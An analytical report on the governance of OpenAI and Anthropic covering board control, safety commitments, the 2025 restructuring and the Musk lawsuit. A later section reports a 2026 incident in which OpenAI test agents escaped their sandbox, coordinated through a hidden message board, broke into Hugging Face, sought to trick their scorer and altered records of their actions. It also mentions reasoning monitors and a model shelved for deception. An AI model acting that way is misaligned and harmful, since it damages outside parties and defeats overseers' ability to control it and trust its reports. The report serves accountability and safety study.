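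The condition that triggers OpenAI's old commitment may already be close to being met. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and at least one outside observer thought Anthropic was ahead. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has given little public indication of how it now regards the commitment. It could argue that the promise applies only if a rival gets close before OpenAI does, which would exclude a near tie, when the promise is most needed.

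### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The directors had the right to do this, and no investor could vote them out. Within five days they had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

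The staff had the most leverage. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many had a lot of money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt without Altman. Critics have suggested that the staff were protecting their wealth, which OpenAI calls an outrageous and unsupported claim. The letter doesn't show whether employees signed for the money or for OpenAI's mission, since the directors had explained so little that someone who cared only about the mission could reasonably have sided with Altman.

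Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power. It offered to hire Altman and Brockman and, according to the staff's letter, had jobs for everyone else at OpenAI. This made the threat to resign much more believable, because employees could expect to continue their work there with plenty of computing power. Investors, including the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return, and Reuters reported that some were considering suing the board.

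The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was a fight over safety, as people often describe it. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, distrust and concern about safety are hard to separate, because a board cannot protect a mission without reliable information from its chief executive.

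Two reports from those days suggest that the directors took the charter quite literally. According to the staff's letter, the directors told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Reuters reported that they asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. In the earlier model, an actor who cares about the result and not about who achieves it behaves this way. Few others with power over OpenAI seem to have shared this attitude.

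The new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat, which Microsoft gave up in July 2024. OpenAI says the nonprofit emerged stronger than ever, with five more independent directors, a whistleblower hotline and a tougher policy on conflicts of interest. These changes should help the board find out what is going on, but they would not help it much against another threat of mass resignation.

### One-fifth of the computing power

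In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI made a promise that is easier to judge. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead a new "superalignment" team to do the work. The promise was a test of OpenAI's commitment because the company could have used the same chips to train or run its products.

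The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, the team's share would fall to 2%.

Even so, OpenAI does not seem to have kept its promise. Leike resigned in May 2024, within hours of the news that Sutskever was leaving. A few days later he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year into the four-year period. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

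In August 2024 Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and presented this as the promise it had made in July 2023. But the original promise was for research on future systems, while the new version would also cover work to stop current chatbots from giving dangerous advice. Neither version included a way for outsiders to check whether OpenAI kept it.

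Management could drop this promise, made in a blog post, without the consent of investors, a court or a public official. OpenAI's next attempt to loosen its commitments did involve public officials, and it went differently.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would keep shares and pay for charitable work in fields such as health and education, but would no longer control the company. After pressure from the attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome.

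| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No special right |
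| Promise to stop and assist | Yes | Not mentioned | Kept with the rest of the charter |
| Profits above the cap | All to the nonprofit | None to the nonprofit | None to the nonprofit |
| Nonprofit's share of the company | About 2% | About 9% to 19% | 26%, and possibly more later |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to all profits above the cap and received a much larger ordinary stake. Whether this was a good bargain depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Let K be the most that investors and staff could ever have received under the caps, and P the total profits that the company eventually pays out. Leaving aside its small earlier stake, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms until P passed K, and P − K after that. Under the new terms it receives 0.26P. The two are equal when

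P − K = 0.26P, so P = K/0.74 ≈ 1.35K

OpenAI has not published how much others would have received under the old terms before the nonprofit got anything, so this example assumes $1 trillion. If the company pays out $800 billion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the old terms and $208 billion under the new ones. If it pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The nonprofit gave up most of the gains from extreme success in return for more money in less extreme cases, and it will probably get that money sooner.

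A charity might sensibly accept that trade. But the cap was also meant to reduce the incentive to gamble, and the new shares do not serve that purpose. The Foundation's right to extra shares may even make the problem worse. It pays out only if the company's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years, which from a starting value of $500 billion means roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation towards speed when caution would be better for the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values these rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

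Microsoft did well out of the deal. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that it kept a 27% stake and gained access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any AGI. Under the previous agreement, OpenAI could have ended that access by declaring that it had built AGI, so the nonprofit might have kept AGI off the market if that was best for humanity. In return, Microsoft gave up, among other things, its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, though Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

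The best-known change of wording, the removal of "safely" from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings, matters less than these terms. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects this removal with the restructuring. But the shorter wording that Willison found in the 2024 filing closely matches the mission sentence in the 2018 charter, which doesn't contain "safely" either. The same edit removed the founders' phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return. That phrase had been hard to reconcile with the facts since 2019, and its removal is better evidence of how the company had changed.

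### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general had a say because OpenAI had begun as a charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings reviewed the plan for more than a year and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for about 18 months, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

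Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the important ones.

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
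- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. The company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell the business.
- The company must publish the charter and report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. The state can hire experts to examine the plan at the Foundation's expense.
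- Within a year, a second member of the Foundation's board must serve only there.

These protections have gaps. The notice period gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. The Foundation's board can give up the special shares that carry its control. Holders of two-thirds of the company's shares can also dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The duty to put the mission first does not clearly cover lobbying. OpenAI has not published the document that fully describes the SSC's powers.

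At the start, the Foundation and the company also had the same directors apart from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the nonprofit's failed attempt to do so in November 2023, and Kolter has since testified that the SSC twice formally requested delays to models. But directors on both boards would need unusual independence to overrule at the Foundation what they had approved at the company.

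Despite these gaps, elected officials preserved part of the mission that OpenAI's own leaders had proposed to drop. This counts against the view that a developer's long-term purpose makes it a safer custodian than people who must face voters. The company does not seriously dispute this account. Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that OpenAI made several changes because of these discussions and was better for them.

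The officials also had local interests. The first item in California's agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue, as one would expect of an elected official. The officials also accepted the end of the cap and of the nonprofit's special authority over AGI. Their power came from charity law, so they could not have used it against a developer that had always been an ordinary company.

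### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had been one of OpenAI's main early donors and now has a rival AI business, sued in 2024 over the company's change of direction. He argued, among other things, that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them.

The outcome of the trial in Oakland, California, depended on whether Musk had sued within the three years allowed for a claim of breach of charitable trust. According to the Daily Journal, he said the breach was complete, or became known to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and the profit caps were removed. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. (Musk's account of the caps conflicts with OpenAI's statement that the capped-profit company still existed in May 2025.)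 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers treated the timing as a factual dispute and left it to the jury.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

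The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Fortune, 2026). It also did not decide OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a competing business (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Reports differ on whether the jurors cleared Microsoft because of the same time limit or did not need to consider it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

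The verdict is therefore poor evidence for either side about OpenAI's conduct, but it does show why donors may struggle to enforce a mission. A mission can erode over many years, and a donor who waits to see whether the harm is real may lose the right to sue. The attorneys general were able to act before the restructuring took effect, and they can continue to supervise the Foundation.

### Drift, overreach and the need for capital

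*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that unusual governance structures such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's are unlikely to withstand pressure to make a profit. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe a problem with takeovers. A buyer who cares only about money offers slightly more for a company's shares than they are worth under its current, more principled managers. Each small shareholder accepts, reasoning that one sale will not change the outcome. The buyer then gains control and abandons the company's principles, even if most shareholders would have preferred to keep them.

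Nobody could buy OpenAI in this way, because the nonprofit appointed the board. Pressure came from the people whose money, computing power and skills the company needed. Some of the best evidence for this is OpenAI's own statement to California that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. Drift can happen without greed. Leaders who sincerely believe that the world needs OpenAI at the front will find each concession reasonable, since the alternative is to fall behind.

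The thesis fits the events of 2019 and November 2023 and the proposal of December 2024 well. It fits the final outcome less well, because the nonprofit kept some of the control it had been about to lose. It did so because two people who did not depend on OpenAI's investors had the power to object.

Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that the directors of 2023 did too much and defeated their own purpose. Later events support this view. The directors lost their seats, Altman returned with the support of staff and investors, and about a year later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The need for money was already a reason to make that change, so the failed dismissal may not have caused the proposal. The directors might also have won if they had prepared the staff and Microsoft and given their reasons. The two accounts are compatible, since the directors had enough legal power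 to start a crisis but too little support from staff and investors to get through it.

OpenAI argues that its mission needs capital. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the restructuring would let the company raise what it needed. The letter to California adds that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion and Google $75 billion on AI in 2025, and warns that AGI could otherwise end up with companies that have no charitable purpose. As an account of what it costs to stay at the frontier, this is hard to dispute, since donations of $130 million would not have lasted long.

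The charter gives mixed support to the claim that OpenAI's mission requires it to stay at the frontier. It says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective, but it also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI helps others succeed. The argument for capital relies on the first statement and mostly leaves out the second. It is most persuasive if every serious rival would use AGI badly, and the letter names Musk's xAI, Meta and Google but not Anthropic.

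OpenAI's need for capital does not justify every change it proposed to raise money. In late 2024 it presented its restructuring plan as necessary. The attorneys general then insisted on nonprofit control, and investors came anyway. An analysis from The Fletcher School at Tufts University put the company's value at more than $500 billion in early February 2026, up from $300 billion in March 2025. OpenAI was then discussing another $30 billion with the Japanese investor SoftBank and up to $60 billion with Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft combined. The first plan would apparently have compromised the mission more than was needed to raise money. OpenAI did succeed in removing the profit cap, so nobody knows whether investors would have put in as much with the cap in place.

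## OpenAI's first year under the attorneys general's conditions

The strongest protection to survive OpenAI's restructuring is the directors' duty to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The following year gives some idea of what that duty changes in practice.

The duty binds only directors, so it does not directly affect decisions that never reach the board. It also allows directors to believe that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead. A director who fears that a delay would give a careless rival the lead could approve a risky release and honestly claim to have considered only the mission.

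### Losses, fundraising and the planned listing

Safety decisions at OpenAI compete with urgent commercial ones. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On that measure, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. By the end of November, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, which Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, described as roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

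Investors have to cover the difference. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, and that its finance chief told staff in August to expect a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner. A company preparing to list wants to keep releasing impressive models and to avoid embarrassing accidents, and it may have to choose between them. The Foundation is not a neutral judge of that choice, because its stake in OpenAI has made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

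### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

The Safety and Security Committee, whose members are part-time Foundation directors, oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It can require extra precautions and halt a release. OpenAI also needs the committee's approval for some safety and security actions, but the contract defining them is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, restarting a dangerous test requires the committee's consent.

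The main evidence that the committee uses its powers is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions. He also said that the company had not resisted.

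This is sworn testimony that a mission body has slowed down a product, which is more than one would expect if nonprofit control were purely illusory. But the quoted answers don't identify the models, the length of the delays or what they cost. The committee dates from 2024, so some of the delays may predate the attorneys general's conditions. The lack of resistance may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays that do the company little harm.

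### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

A much harder test came in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The models worked on difficult exercises as agents, taking many steps without human direction. Some of the agents escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

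Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times investigation that also appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no new security measures followed. Other staff told The New York Times that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey make many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman is not closely involved. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and acts promptly on reported flaws.

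This exchange is close to a pure test of whether OpenAI would follow its mission when doing so required a sacrifice. The mission required better monitoring, the release schedule required speed, and the executives chose speed. The newspaper saw the emails, but the only evidence that nothing changed afterwards is the employees' word. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blamed a greedy company and a government that "does nothing to stop them". A sincere fear of falling behind could explain the reply as well as greed does, as with OpenAI's earlier concessions to investors.

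OpenAI then missed several chances to prevent the attack or notice it sooner. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Sabin, Not For Private Gain, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission | The warning did not reach the leaders who later needed it |
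| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | The security team repaired the service and evaluations resumed |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents got out again and attacked Hugging Face | Staff did not notice |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
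| 19 to 21 July | A security alert led to an investigation | OpenAI stopped the runs, traced the attack to its own agents and made this public |

The failure to pass on information was probably more important than the decision of 27 June, although that decision looks worst in hindsight. Responders knew about the message board that day, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash still did not know it existed eight days later. Those leaders fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume, which might have been reasonable if the crash had been an ordinary fault.

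OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It has since estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, about a week passed between the height of the attack and the discovery of who was responsible.

The harm came within weeks of the decisions that allowed it, so even a company that cared only about the next two months would have had good reason to act differently. A long-term mission does not ensure that staff share a warning with the right colleague. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, so this kind of accident has happened at companies with and without a mission body. Not For Private Gain argues, plausibly, that OpenAI's was the most serious. OpenAI's incident involved hundreds of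 agents working together, while the Anthropic and Meta incidents came from configuration mistakes that Not For Private Gain attributes to an outside vendor.

The SSC's share of the blame is hard to judge. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody had, its power to intervene was of little use. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the committee would never have considered it if it waited for a release decision.

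### Who investigated, and what they could ask

OpenAI invited two outside groups to study what its agents had done: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

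Forlini reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the exercises as intended. The most common motive given in their reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some altered the records of what they had done.

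The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. But OpenAI had limited their work to the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the decision of 27 June and the employees' emails, which matter more for judging OpenAI as a custodian. METR praised the access as an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes. Both reactions seem fair, since OpenAI showed outsiders far more than it had to but also decided which questions they could answer.

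Public officials can seek information from AI developers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's attorney general announced an investigation in September. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". This gives the allegation some support, although a signal that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of many at the time.

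The suit shows that elected officials remained interested in OpenAI after approving its restructuring, and that their supervision had limits. They had secured a duty for directors and a committee with the power to intervene, but neither prevented the harm that brought them to court a year later.

### The pauses and the model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI was much more cautious after the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the first pause covered some aspects of training. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, and staff moved to security and safety work. OpenAI called the cost significant but gave no figure. On 26 August it wrote that the run was still on hold while it gathered evidence about its models' behaviour. The run restarted two days later.

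OpenAI also changed its rules on who can stop or restart a run. On 27 June the tests had continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop them. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In September, OpenAI made a more obvious sacrifice when it dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

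This is some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company had already spent the money to train the model, so it gave up sales and saved little. It also acted on a test result before the model reached the public, whereas the summer's pause followed an attack.

But by late September two states were investigating OpenAI, and a second accident could have damaged its plans to go public, so a company that cared only about the next year might well have shelved the model too. Before July, the mission and the release schedule conflicted, and executives kept to the schedule. After July, they had a commercial reason for caution. The delay was also fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

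OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases more generally. If the requirements still slow releases once the investigations are over and a rival is ahead, that will be stronger evidence of a long horizon than any pause in 2026. However, management set these requirements and could relax them.

### The broad safety framework and the enforceable one

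OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, is its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. In May 2026 OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and with a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared them and found that the newer one left out several commitments.

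| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Judging risks and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible | No such role |
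| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework watered-down and doubts OpenAI's commitment to whatever it omits. That may be too harsh, because the older framework remains in effect and any company's lawyers would promise as little as possible in a document that can lead to fines. Still, the comparison shows which promises OpenAI was willing to make legally enforceable. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, or about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. The reluctance to risk even that is striking. (A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaking the law with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes.)

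A more serious weakness of the Preparedness Framework is that it does not describe safeguards for models with critical capabilities, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI promised to review the document at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. In August 2026 it made a preliminary finding that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, so it had to work out the safeguards while those models were already in development.

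OpenAI recognised the problem, promised an update and slowed training in the meantime, pausing many Astra workloads and continuing others under tighter security. On a plain reading, the framework required a full stop, at least until the new safeguards were ready. The company had identified this danger well in advance but put off the hardest part of preparing for it, a kind of neglect that people usually blame on politicians.

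### Assessors inside the company

In November 2026 OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

The embedded assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay. This is a substantial change from a year earlier, when OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced contract terms that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI has accepted a real risk, because an unfavourable report shortly before a listing could be expensive. But each assessor works within a scope agreed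 with the company, and none has authority to stop a training run. They can make a bad decision more embarrassing for OpenAI, but only while it continues to give them access.

### What the critics' audits found

Five people from two advocacy groups wrote Not For Private Gain's September 2026 audit: Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. They are not neutral, since they regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but they are careful in the audit about what they do not know.

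A group of lawyers rated OpenAI on 20 commitments and judged it compliant on five, including the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases. They presumed compliance on eight more because they had no sign of a breach. They called OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the duty to consider only the mission, the resources for the Foundation and the independence of the company's directors. Of the other four, one was partly met, one was uncertain and two were not yet due. Though committed to the task, the lawyers could confirm only a quarter of the promises from public information.

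The audit found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the SSC oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The auditors take his testimony as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the Foundation's supervisory role. Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, so his remark is weaker evidence than they suggest, but it does not resolve the complaint that part-time directors need help.

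The *OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared in November, is harsher. It comes from critics who wrote to California's attorney general in May, arguing that the board structure could not preserve independent oversight. It concludes that a year of OpenAI's behaviour has proven them right.

Some of their criticism is overstated. They write in one place that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, and in another that this took about two years. The longer period must be correct, because OpenAI dissolved one of the four, the superalignment team, in May 2024, before the restructuring. They also say the Foundation met a deadline for a new director at the last minute, but it did so about six weeks early.

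That director is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and is better qualified than most people to question the company's safety claims. He joined the Foundation's board on 9 September, meeting the requirement for a second director who does not also sit on the company's board. The *Report Card* treats the choice as public relations during an uproar over safety. Even if that was the motive, he can ask difficult questions. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serve on the company's board, so he and Kolter would need to persuade at least four of them to win a vote of the full board.

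Several of those nine have other interests in OpenAI's growth. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors who served before Christiano arrived had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The *Report Card* gives the example of a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreement. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares in Cerebras. Directors have a duty to ignore stockholders' returns in safety decisions, but those with shares in a chip maker still have private reasons to want OpenAI to buy more chips.

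OpenAI's annual report on its progress towards the mission was supposed to make this easier to judge. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had published none by early September. Not For Private Gain asked that the report explain when the SSC learned of the escapes, what staff and money the committee has, and whether OpenAI still stands by its promise to stop and assist. Answers would help the attorneys general decide whether the Foundation is really in control, but they would come more than three months after the attack and four months after the alert that somebody could have acted on.

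## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock market listing

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has always been a company, so no attorney general represents humanity in its affairs. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is meant to protect Anthropic's mission, gets its power from rules about who elects directors. Anthropic's founders and lawyers wrote those rules, and the company changed several of them before its shares began trading in November 2026.

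### The design of 2023

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave them to the trust. The five trustees use these shares to elect directors. At first they could elect one of the company's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. The account doesn't give the dates or amounts.

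The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They can ask the company for information and resources, though it may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. They also receive advance notice of some major decisions.

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider whether they should stay. As at Ben & Jerry's, the trustees' idea of the mission may change over the years.

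Most trusts have beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim. Under its founding agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Members of the public, whom the trust aims to benefit, cannot enforce it.

The designers allowed three ways to make major changes to the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, which Morley and his co-authors call a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. They did not publish the size of that majority, but it would grow over time as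 Anthropic's technology became more powerful and commitment to the mission mattered more.

They describe the trust as a "modest experiment" and say the founders believed safety and commercial success go together. On this view, Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If that is right, the trustees will seldom have to choose between the mission and profit, so the trust matters most if this view is sometimes wrong.

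### A majority that lasted less than six weeks

The trust appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024 and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in 2025. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that its appointees now made up a majority of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust's progress, says the deadline for this was September 2027, so Anthropic seems to have kept its promise more than a year early. But the trust had gone almost three years without appointing a majority of the board, and in May investors valued the company at $965 billion.

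After Kreps left the board on 22 May, it had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), posting on the forum LessWrong, found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. Until the trustees filled the empty seat, their directors could not outvote the others if Dario Amodei, the chief executive, disagreed with them. Nobody had taken the majority away from the trustees, but they had still not filled the seat in late October, five months after Kreps left.

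The trustees themselves have changed almost completely. Two of the first five, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, were known for their work on risks from AI, and the other three ran charities. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic praised for his background in law, governance and international affairs, joined the trust and has since left. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office in October:

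- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair and the only one of the first five who remains, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

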